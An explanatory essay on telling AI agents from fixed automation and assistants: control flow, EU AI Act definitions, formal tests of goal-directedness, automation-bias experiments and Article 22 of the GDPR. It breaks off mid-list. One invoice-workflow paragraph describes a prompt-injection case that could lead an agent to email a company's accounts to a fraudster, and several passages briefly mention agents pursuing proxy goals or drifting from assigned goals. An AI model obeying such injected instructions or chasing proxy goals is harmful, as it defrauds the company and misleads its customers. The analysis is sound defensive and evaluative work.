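The difference between agents and programs was already in dispute in 1996, when Franklin and Graesser published *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* The paper defines an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time. The system must pursue its own agenda, and its actions must affect what it senses later.

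Franklin and Graesser use a payroll program as an example of a mere program. It takes in data and produces payments, and you could describe this as sensing and acting. But its output doesn't normally affect what it senses later. Paying an employee for March, for example, doesn't change the hours on April's timesheet. The program also fails the requirement to act over time, because it runs once and then "goes into a coma" until someone calls it again. Franklin and Graesser ask whether a payroll program that called itself on a certain day of the month would count as an agent under a looser definition from IBM. It still wouldn't meet their own definition, because the payments wouldn't affect the next timesheet.

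They draw the same distinction between a spell checker that a writer runs on a document, which is typically not an agent, and one that corrects errors as the writer types, which might be.

The refund agent meets the condition that an agent's actions affect what it senses later. It asks a customer whether the grinder works, and the reply becomes part of its next input. The refund script doesn't meet the condition, because paying one refund has no effect on the next parcel scan. But a thermostat meets the whole definition, since the heating it switches on changes the temperature it measures. Franklin and Graesser accept this result and admit that their class of agents is probably too large to be useful without further requirements.

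"Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?" lists flexibility as an optional property of agents, defined as "actions are not scripted". The control-flow test makes this property essential, which excludes the thermostat because an engineer wrote its rule. The paper also requires that an agent's actions affect what it senses later. This condition helps distinguish the router, whose model makes a choice but never receives the result, from the open loop, whose model uses the result of each action to choose the next. Whether a system has an "agenda" concerns its goals and needs a separate test.

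### The legal line between AI and ordinary software

The EU's AI Act makes a different distinction, between AI systems and other software. Its definition, like the OECD's, depends on whether a system infers how to generate its outputs. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain this criterion but aren't binding. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

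According to the guidelines, "infers" refers largely to how developers build a system. They must use an AI technique, which can be machine learning or an approach based on logic and encoded knowledge. Early expert systems for medical diagnosis qualify under the second heading, because they drew conclusions about patients from knowledge that doctors had supplied. Software that only executes rules written by people doesn't qualify. The guidelines describe several kinds of system that fall outside:

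- basic data processing, such as a database search for last month's customers or a dashboard of sales figures
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that looks ahead with the minimax algorithm and scores positions by preset rules
- simple prediction, such as using last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast
- systems that improve mathematical optimisation, such as a learned model that speeds up an established physics simulation

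The boundary is unclear in places. The European Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques, yet excludes the chess program, which works by searching.

*When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026) finds a similar problem with regression, a standard statistical method for fitting a formula to data. The guidelines say that regression models can infer but don't go beyond basic data processing, whereas the Act's recital says that the capacity to infer goes beyond it.

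Poretschkin and Naeven built two credit scorecards from the same 150,000 records. Algorithms chose the cut-off points and variables for one, and people chose them for the other. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the automated scorecard scored 0.8517 at separating people who defaulted from those who didn't, and the manual one scored 0.8502. Although they perform almost equally well, on one reading of the guidelines the automated scorecard is an AI system and the manual one may not be.

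A system can pass this legal test without being an agent. The Commission's example of machine learning is a spam filter trained on emails that people have labelled. It is an AI system, but it only sorts each message into "spam" or "not spam" and chooses no steps. The Act does require autonomy, but the Commission counts a system as autonomous even if a person has to enter its input, provided that it generates the output by itself. The complaint-summary workflow and the router are also AI systems under the Act, because both use a language model. The Commission expects the Act to impose no duties on most AI systems.

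### A workflow that reads invoices

Suppose a company uses a language model to read suppliers' invoices. The model extracts the supplier, order number and amount from each PDF. Ordinary code then looks up the order and pays the invoice if the amounts match and are below $5,000. It sends everything else to a clerk.

The system is fixed automation with a model step, because the company wrote the condition that determines which branch runs and the model only supplies a value for it. A misreading can still change the branch. If the model misreads $1,900 as $9,100, the invoice goes to the clerk. The system is also an AI system in EU law and moves money unattended, but neither fact changes the classification.

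The classification also matters for security. If a fraudster hides instructions in an invoice, the model might return a false amount or order number, but it can't email the company's accounts to the fraudster because the workflow has no step for sending email. A model running in an open loop with an email tool might send them.

*A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* describes a real system with a similar structure that assigns customs codes to goods. The levels of the tariff set the stages (chapter, heading, then subheading), and the model reasons within each one. The argument for this design is that fixed stages make results less variable, errors easier to trace and costs easier to control. This argument holds only if the stages are known in advance. If the invoice company gave the model search tools and a loop, and told it to find missing orders however it could,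 that step would become an agent inside the workflow.

### A very large decision tree

A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the branch to follow. Suppose an insurer's staff have written one with 40,000 branches to handle claims. Its size makes it harder to check, no employee can remember all of it, and its results may surprise the people who wrote it. It is still fixed automation, because people specified every branch before the first claim arrived and the system has no choice of steps.

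The case is harder if an algorithm built the tree from past claims. Poretschkin and Naeven treat such trees as a fairly strong form of inference, because data determine their structure as well as the numbers in them. Such a tree is likely to be an AI system under the Act, and it no longer counts as software whose conditions people wrote.

Whether a learned decision tree is part of an agent depends on how the insurer uses it. A tree that labels each claim "pay" or "review" works like the spam filter or the router. But the insurer could run the tree in a loop, where it picks a tool, receives the result and picks again until it closes the claim. The system would then pass the control-flow test, because a learned model would be choosing the steps.

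"Fixed in advance" has to mean that someone specified the steps. A learned tree always gives the same answer to the same input, but that doesn't show that anyone specified its steps. If predictable output were enough to make steps fixed, the test would also exclude a language model set to avoid randomness. The learned tree does have a practical advantage, since an auditor can read its branches, which nobody can do with a large language model.

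### An agent that writes a script and runs it unattended

Sometimes a model chooses the steps, but ordinary code carries them out. Claude Code has offered a feature like this, called "dynamic workflows", since spring 2026. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) explains that developers could already write "static" workflows to co-ordinate several copies of Claude, but these had to be generic enough to handle every case. With dynamic workflows, Claude writes a program for the particular task.

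Anthropic's documentation distinguishes dynamic workflows from Claude's normal operation by "who holds the plan". Normally, Claude decides turn by turn what to do next. In a dynamic workflow, a script contains the loop and the branches, and separate software runs it in the background. The script can start subagents, which are copies of Claude with their own tasks. The script can't use random numbers or read the clock, so that relaunching it repeats the same calls to subagents.

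It is better to start from the user's request than from the running script, which an evaluator might call fixed automation if they looked at nothing else. No steps existed when the user asked for the work. The model then chose them and set them running, so the whole system is an agent, even if the model makes all its choices in the first minute and the script runs for six hours.

Who wrote the steps doesn't alone determine whether they are fixed in advance. If a programmer asks Claude for a refund script, then reads, tests and installs it, the shop has fixed automation, just as if the programmer had typed every line. Someone could inspect the steps before they took effect. Claude Code can also allow this by showing users the planned phases and letting them read the script before they approve it, but some settings let the script start without asking. If a user approves the script without reading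 it, their consent is on record, but nobody has checked the steps.

Users can also save a script and run it again as a command. If a company reruns a script every Friday, the order of the script's main steps is now fixed in advance. Any subagents the script starts still choose their own steps, so the company has a fixed workflow with agents inside it.

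## Testing whether a system pursues a goal

The control-flow test shows what chooses the steps, but not whether the steps serve a goal. The OECD's comparison showed that most definitions of an agent mention goals or objectives, but an evaluator can't find a goal by reading the scaffold. The refund agent's instruction, "Resolve the complaint", shows only what the shop asked for. The system might work towards resolving complaints, or towards something that usually looks the same, such as getting customers to stop writing.

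A thermostat can be described as a switch that turns the heating on when the room falls below 20°C, or as trying to keep the room at 20°C. Both descriptions fit everything it does. If a system has a goal whenever someone can describe it as having one, then the thermostat has a goal, and so does a falling stone, which can be described as trying to reach the ground.

### Dennett's intentional stance

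The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed judging descriptions of a system as pursuing a goal by how well they predict its behavior. An observer who takes the "intentional stance" treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs and desires. The observer could instead take the "physical stance" and predict from the laws of physics, or take the "design stance" and assume that the system works as its designer intended.

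The intentional stance predicts the refund script's behavior poorly. An observer who thinks the script wants to satisfy customers would expect it to refund the cracked grinder, but it does nothing. Its one-line rule predicts its behavior perfectly. Nobody could work out the refund agent's next tool call from the billions of numbers inside its language model, but assuming that the agent is trying to resolve the complaint and can pay up to $200 gives a fair idea of what it will do.

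Dennett (1981), in *True believers*, argues that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well is a believer in the fullest sense. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about a system's real nature. An evaluator doesn't need to settle this disagreement, because both views rely on the same evidence about behaviour.

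### Comparing goals with rules

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the stance into a calculation. They compare "device" models, which map inputs directly to outputs, with "agent" models, which choose outputs to achieve a goal. If the two kinds start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

```
P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)
```

G is the probability that the agent models assign to the observed behaviour, and D is the probability that the device models assign to it. Each is a weighted average over many models, so one model among thousands that fits the behaviour by chance has little effect.

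Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device model was a table of reactions, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn". An agent model had one of the balloons as its goal and usually took the best step towards it. The table gives the negative logarithm of D and of G for several paths. Lower numbers mean better predictions, and a gap of 1 means one kind of model made the path about 2.7 times as probable as the other did.

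| Path of the triangle | Device models | Agent models | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moves at random | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with 92% probability |

The slow route shows that a system can be bad at reaching its goal and still count as an agent. It is less clear that the wall-following path indicates an agent. Orseau and colleagues think a simple rule explains that path better than a goal of avoiding walls, though they acknowledge that the goal is a tempting explanation. Their calculation couldn't test this because it included only the four balloons as possible goals.

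The thermostat is a borderline case because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state. Orseau and colleagues think there is a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward the Go program AlphaGo's policy network, even though it only reacts to the current board. Describing its mechanism would take a huge list of numbers, whereas the description "it wants to win" is short.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

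MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score a system against a particular goal. They write the goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and compare its predictions with random guessing:

```
score = average of [ log P(action | goal) − log(1/n) ]
```

P(action | goal) is the probability that a model pursuing the goal would take the action the system took, and n is the number of available actions. The model acts at random when its rationality setting is zero, and picks the better action more reliably as the setting increases. MacDermott and colleagues use whichever setting best predicts the system's actions, so they don't assume that the system is competent. If the system makes several decisions, they add up the scores.

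In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting model gives that choice a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the model's predictions is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its movements can be predicted equally well from the cheese's location.

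The score also depends on how hard the goal is. In a grid world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues widened the target from one square to up to four. The best strategy's score fell because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

The method can wrongly give the refund script the top score, because a utility function that rewards paying for returned parcels under $50 and penalises all other payments predicts the script perfectly. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation can get the top score for the goal of doing exactly that. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend scoring systems on outcomes separate from their own actions, and warn that scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little.

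### Changing what an action achieves

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that Orseau's method considers only what a system actually does, so it could lead us to attribute a goal to something that fits a task by luck. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe stops water very well, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. The paper defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, meaning their rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world differently.

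Another example has a mouse on ice choosing whether to go left or right for cheese. It ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If it heads left, the probability is 30%. Changing q to 0.1 swaps the two probabilities. A mouse that learns of the change over repeated trials and starts heading left counts as an agent under this test.

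Kenton and colleagues draw this as a causal graph with variables for the mouse's decision (D), where it ends up (X), and whether it gets the cheese (U). Each variable has a "mechanism", the rule that determines it. If changing the mechanism of U changes the mechanism of D, the mouse's decision rule depends on where the cheese is. A further check is to cut the link between D and X, so that the decision no longer affects where the mouse ends up. A mouse that chooses for the sake of the cheese should then stop responding to the cheese's location.

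On this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, because the training process adapts but the finished policy no longer changes.

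### The causal test at the refund desk

Suppose the shop changes its payment system so that a refund also closes the customer's account and cancels any other orders. A customer waiting for a $400 espresso machine would now lose it by accepting a $120 refund for a cracked grinder.

The refund script keeps paying for every scanned parcel under $50 because its conditions don't include anything about accounts. The refund agent also keeps paying if nobody tells it about the change and the payment tool still reports only "paid". This isn't evidence that the agent lacks a goal, since Kenton's mouse also had to be able to learn of the change.

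Now suppose someone updates the payment tool's description, which the scaffold includes in the model's input. If the agent starts checking for open orders and asks customers whether they still want a refund, it has adapted, with the same model and the same instruction. An evaluator should trace where any such change comes from:

| Source of the change | Example | What adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | A programmer adds a condition to the script, or the manager tells the agent never to refund customers with open orders | The programmer or manager; the system follows a new rule |
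| Training | The vendor retrains the model on cases where refunds closed accounts | The training process; the deployed system changes only when it receives the new model |
| Prompt | The same model reads the new description, or a customer's angry reply, and chooses different steps | The deployed system |

The refund agent keeps no memory between complaints. An angry reply can change how it treats that customer, but it would make the same mistake with the next customer unless somebody updated the description. Its ability to use such information comes from training, even when the information arrives in the prompt.

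A programmer could also have foreseen the change and given the script a condition for refunds that close accounts, so that the script would respond too. Evaluators should therefore try several changes that nobody is likely to have written a rule for, and repeat each test because a language model's choices vary from run to run. They should also try an irrelevant change, such as renaming the tool. If the agent's decisions shift just as much, its response to the account closures is poor evidence of a goal.

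The router from the control-flow test would probably fail, because it is prompted only to choose a label and isn't told what each label triggers. The refund assistant could pass, because it may recommend a replacement instead if it learns that refunds close accounts, although a clerk still makes every payment. The causal test can therefore distinguish the script from systems that respond to consequences, but not an assistant from an agent.

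### Does the answer depend on the observer?

The refund agent's result depends on treating the prompt as news about the world. On a stricter reading, the model's policy covers every possible prompt, and it never changed. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that all judgements of agency depend on choices like this, which together make up a "reference frame". They take four properties from an existing account of agency and argue that each one depends on the frame:

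- A boundary between the system and its surroundings. The refund script is not an agent on its own, but together with its programmer it could be.
- Being the source of its own actions. The answer depends on which causes the observer includes in the model, as Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge.
- A goal. A broken thermostat that always sets 20°C could have the goal of setting 20°C, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
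- Adaptation. An observer can count any change in output as adapting, or can regard a system that always gives the same output for the same input as fixed.

One reply is to choose the frame that predicts best, which Abel and colleagues mention as a possible principle. A contributor to the forum discussion *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter* suggests also requiring the description to predict behaviour in new situations. The rock's supposed goal adds nothing to what physics already predicts.

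Dennett's defenders can also deny that a useful description is merely subjective. A passage on Lancaster University's course page *The intentional stance* describes imaginary Martians who can predict humanity's future from physics alone. They would still miss real patterns in human behaviour if they never saw people as having beliefs and goals.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of reference frame arbitrary, but their argument mainly shows that an observer has to choose one. A train's speed also depends on the reference frame, yet railways can enforce speed limits because everyone measures speed relative to the track. Evaluators of software can likewise use the deployed configuration as their common frame, excluding the programmers and the vendor's training process.

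Deciding how finely to specify the goal is a harder problem, which Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. A mouse heading for cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure, because it shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They also argue that the calculations become unmanageable when several agents respond to one another.

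The problem of detail is less serious when an evaluator is comparing particular goals, because they can look for cases where those goals lead to different actions. Suppose a customer stops replying before the refund agent has resolved the complaint. A system working to resolve complaints would follow up or pass the case to a clerk, while one working only to stop customers writing would do nothing more.

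### Measurements on language models

Goals are harder to infer for language models than for animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that an observer can usually assume an animal wants to eat, flee, fight or mate, and can then infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain. Researchers can work around this uncertainty by giving the model a goal and checking how well the model pursues it.

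Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, did this with eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They measured whether a model makes full use of the abilities it has:

```
score = (actual − random) / (achievable − random)
```

"Actual" is the model's average result, "random" is the result of choosing actions at random, and "achievable" is what the model could do if it fully used its abilities. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy height measurements that it could repeat. Everitt and colleagues estimated its measuring ability in a separate task that involved only measuring. If random stacking gave 15 cm, and the model built 17 cm but could have built 18 cm by fully using its abilities, it would score 0.67.

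Most of the models weren't fully goal-directed. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them. A prompt telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to its estimated potential. Everitt and colleagues ran these tests in spring 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. A low score is also ambiguous, because training may have given a model a competing goal, such as finishing quickly.

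In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues looked for behaviour that didn't serve the assigned goal. They had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids to a target square. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

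An observer could call that a second goal or a mistake, and behaviour alone doesn't show which it is. Arghal and colleagues therefore also used "probes", small programs trained to read information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid and some planned moves, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with both. This supports the view that the model was working towards the target. Ordinary buyers of a hosted product can't use this method, because they have no access to the model's internal activity.

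The most direct test of Dennett's idea concerns beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in each of three fields: screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions required a probability and others a decision, such as whether to accept a bet. For each case, Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number from some of the answers, treated it as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest.

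Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Treating a capable model as having beliefs is therefore useful for prediction, at least in yes-or-no problems like these. The accuracy of these predictions isn't evidence that the model has goals of its own, since many of the prompts specified the payoffs.

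A simpler method is to count how often a model mentions its goal, but this is weak evidence because a model can pursue a goal without writing it down. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) analysed 946 turn summaries from models playing the board game Risk. Gemini's plans mentioned the final goal 58.5% of the time, compared with 3.1% for Claude, 1.4% for Kimi and 0.4% for GPT-5.1. Turns with such plans gained an average of 5.2 territories, compared with 4.1 for other turns. However, Gemini mentioned the goal more often when it already held many territories.

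Failing to act can also be evidence. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift in stock-trading agents, counts both purchases that conflict with the assigned goal and failures to sell shares left over from an earlier goal. At the refund desk, an evaluator who read only the payment log would miss complaints that the agent should have passed to a clerk but didn't.

### Using goal tests in a classification

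The causal test is the most practical of the three formal methods, because the shop can try it on a copy of the refund desk with dummy payments. The evaluator should record the goal, who set it, which consequences the test changed, how the system learned of each change, and what it did differently. Even when the results don't change the system's class, they may show that the system is pursuing the wrong goal.

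A product manual can't replace these trials, because it may state the vendor's intended goal but rarely describes what the system does when an action stops serving that goal. Old logs are enough only if the consequences of an action happened to change while the system was running. Computing MacDermott's score also requires running different strategies in the system's environment, which a customer of a hosted service may not be able to do.

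None of these methods sets a threshold for calling a system an agent. Orseau's probability depends on which goals and rules the evaluator lists. Everitt's score measures how fully a model uses its abilities, so an agent that put little effort into its goal would score low. MacDermott's score grows with the number of decisions. A single choice between two actions can't score above 0.69, while 20 choices among three tools could reach about 22. A cut-off of 1 would therefore exclude every system that makes only one yes-or-no decision, even if it always chose the action that best served its goal.

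## Testing whether a system recommends or acts

An evaluator can tell an agent from an assistant by checking whether any of the system's outputs changes something outside the conversation before a person has decided. For example, a refund assistant and a refund agent might both look up an order and conclude that the customer is owed money for a cracked grinder. The assistant would then advise a clerk to issue the refund, while the agent would issue it directly.

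"The conversation" here means the exchange between the system and the person who makes the decision. For the refund assistant, that person is the clerk, so the customer is outside the conversation. A system that tells the customer a refund is coming has acted, even if no money has moved, because the customer may now throw the grinder away.

The refund script also acts, so this test doesn't distinguish agents from fixed automation. A system that acts is an agent only if it also chooses its own steps.

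### Four kinds of access

The evaluator can apply the test to each tool on the description form.

| Access | Refund desk example | What happens if nobody looks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read access | Looks up the order | Nothing changes | Recommends |
| Draft awaiting release | Fills in a payment that a clerk must release | The draft stays in the queue | Recommends |
| Action that runs unless stopped | Schedules a payment for 5 pm, which a clerk can cancel | The shop pays | Acts |
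| Write access | Pays the customer | The shop has already paid | Acts |

A draft payment counts as a recommendation only if the payment software blocks its release until a clerk approves it. If the system holds credentials that can release payments, and only its instructions require it to wait for the clerk, it has write access. The clerk's click is an approval point, which also limits the system's autonomy.

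A system that schedules a payment to go out unless a clerk cancels it is acting, because the payment doesn't need anyone's approval. A clerk who doesn't cancel it may have agreed with it or may not have seen it, and it goes out either way. These payments are easy to mistake for drafts because a clerk can prevent both, but a draft goes out only if the clerk approves it.

Read access can have effects too. If the assistant searches the web for a customer's name and address, the search company receives that personal data. Small changes to records also count as actions. An assistant that marks a customer as "possible fraud" has changed a record that another clerk may later rely on, even if it never handles a payment.

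Sorting is harder to classify because it can be both a recommendation and an action. Suppose an assistant ranks complaints by urgency and the clerks get through only the top fifty each day. The ranking is a recommendation for those fifty, but it works as an action on the rest because it delays their answers without anyone considering them.

### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy matrix

A system that can edit one field in a database acts, and so does a system that can empty a bank account. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade such differences as "efficacy", which combines how much a system can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. They distinguish three environments:

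- Simulated: a contained space, such as a game of Go, that people can often reset.
- Mediated: the real world, but only through people who interpret the system's output, make a decision or carry it out.
- Physical: the system affects tangible objects without a person in between, and its effects may be irreversible.

| Degree of impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |
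| Constrained: few actions, or small and temporary effects | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Intermediate: substantial and lasting changes | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Comprehensive: close to full control | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say the grades are rough guides and the weight of each column may need adjusting. To show why efficacy matters, they contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute transactions worth millions of dollars. They don't grade either system.

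The trading adviser belongs in the mediated column. If it serves a few private investors, its impact is probably constrained, which makes it E.2, the grade Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5. If a large fund follows its advice, E.3 is more plausible.

The trading executor doesn't fit any column, because it makes real trades without going through a person, but shares aren't physical objects. The closest precedent is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place at E.3 because it works mainly through people but can also affect the world more directly by calling other software. A sensible fix is to read "physical" as "direct", so that the column covers any real change a system makes without going through a person. An executor with a small spending limit would then be E.3, and one that trades millions would be E.4 or higher.

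On that reading, an adviser to a large fund and an executor with a small limit get the same grade. They may well be able to do similar damage, but only the executor acts, so an evaluator should record the column as well as the grade.

### Is advice a form of action?

Advising seems to differ in kind from acting, although the matrix's above-zero grade for advice could suggest that it is a weak form of acting. An adviser that persuades a thousand investors to sell can move a share price as surely as an executor can. A newspaper column of share tips can do the same, but few people would say that the newspaper had traded, because its readers made the trades and each could have ignored the column.

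Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition of a "mediated" environment doesn't distinguish people who decide from people who only carry out decisions. A junior broker might have the job of typing in whatever order appears on the screen. The environment is mediated under their definition because a person stands between the system and the market, but the broker decides nothing, so the system is trading through the broker.

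Advice is better treated as influence than as action, as long as the person who receives it makes the decision. This is hard to verify when the person nearly always accepts the advice.

### Experiments with wrong advice

A high rate of agreement with a system's advice does not by itself show that people rely on it too heavily, because following good advice is usually sensible. Researchers therefore test for this over-reliance, called automation bias, by giving people wrong advice and counting how many follow it.

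*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it.

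In a later experiment, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9. When participants gained or lost money on each answer and received a reminder before every question, those with AI still declined to answer only 8% of the time, up from 2%, compared with 41% for those without AI. Few people have a professional interest in film trivia, so these results may exaggerate what happens at work.

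Trained professionals also follow wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from summer 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others.

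In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose candidates for 16 jobs with help from simulated AI. The candidates were equally qualified, but some of the recommendations favoured particular racial groups. Without AI, or with neutral AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. With severely biased AI, they chose the candidates it recommended about 90% of the time, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The same article cites a survey in which 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they reject nobody without human review. If their reviewers behave like the participants, the review removes little of the bias.

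Other experiments found much less automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials, and West Point cadets did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong AI advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgement about whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample. In another 29, correct advice led an expert to correct a mistake.

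The pathologists had made their own estimate before they saw the AI's, which may partly explain the low figure. Being familiar with the work probably helps too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared earlier experiments and found much weaker automation bias, or none, when experts did tasks that matched their real jobs. Many of the experiments that found a strong effect used paid online participants with no stake in the task.

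Evidence from working clinics is rarer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients. A classifier trained to tell the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't did little better than chance, which suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot's assessments. The trial doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious error by the chatbot.

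How the review is designed also changes the result. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested 72 physicians on six cases, again with errors in three of the recommendations. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on three other models' ratings. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw the recommendations alone.

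Feedback can also help people reject bad advice. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, participants in one experiment rejected faulty advice 42% of the time, up from 20%, when they received immediate feedback and a small bonus for correct answers. A clerk at a refund desk may never get such feedback about which refunds were mistakes.

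The experiments don't show that human review generally works or generally fails. They also provide little evidence about rare errors. In the two physician trials, half of the altered sets of advice were wrong, whereas a clerk using a good product might see one bad recommendation in a hundred.

### Credit scores and Article 22 of the GDPR

European data protection law already has to distinguish advice from decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation might try to avoid the rule by calling its software's output a recommendation.

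The Court of Justice of the EU considered a version of this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its business customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

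The Court ruled that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reached this result in three steps:

1. "Decision" is a broad term that can include the calculation of a person's creditworthiness.
2. SCHUFA produced the score by automated processing alone.
3. The score affected people significantly, because the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

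Because the Court treated the score as the decision, it didn't have to settle how carefully the bank's staff had considered the score. The Court did this mainly to prevent organisations from avoiding Article 22 by dividing the work between them. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain its automated score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally wouldn't have the information.

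As a result, the duties under Article 22 apply to the scoring company as well as the lender, as Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. Such scoring is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The safeguards include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

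The ruling sets no threshold for how often a lender must follow scores before it "draws strongly" on them. According to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, it was clearer that SCHUFA had automated the score than that a score could be a decision, and the Court relied on the German court's description of what lenders do. A company whose customers often depart from its scores could therefore argue that the ruling doesn't apply to it.

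It is also unclear how far the Court's reasoning applies to an assistant that a company runs for its own staff. The Court was concerned about a gap between two organisations, whereas a shop that runs its own refund assistant has all the information itself. Refusing a $120 refund may also be too minor for Article 22 to apply. Article 22 is more likely to apply to a bank whose staff accept nearly everything its own lending assistant recommends.

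Article 22 doesn't depend on whether the software is an agent. A score from a fixed formula could count as a decision, while an agent that books meeting rooms would probably fall outside the rule.

### Decision support in US medical software

US law draws a similar line for software that advises clinicians. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some of this software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, a software function must meet all four of these criteria:

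- It isn't intended to acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
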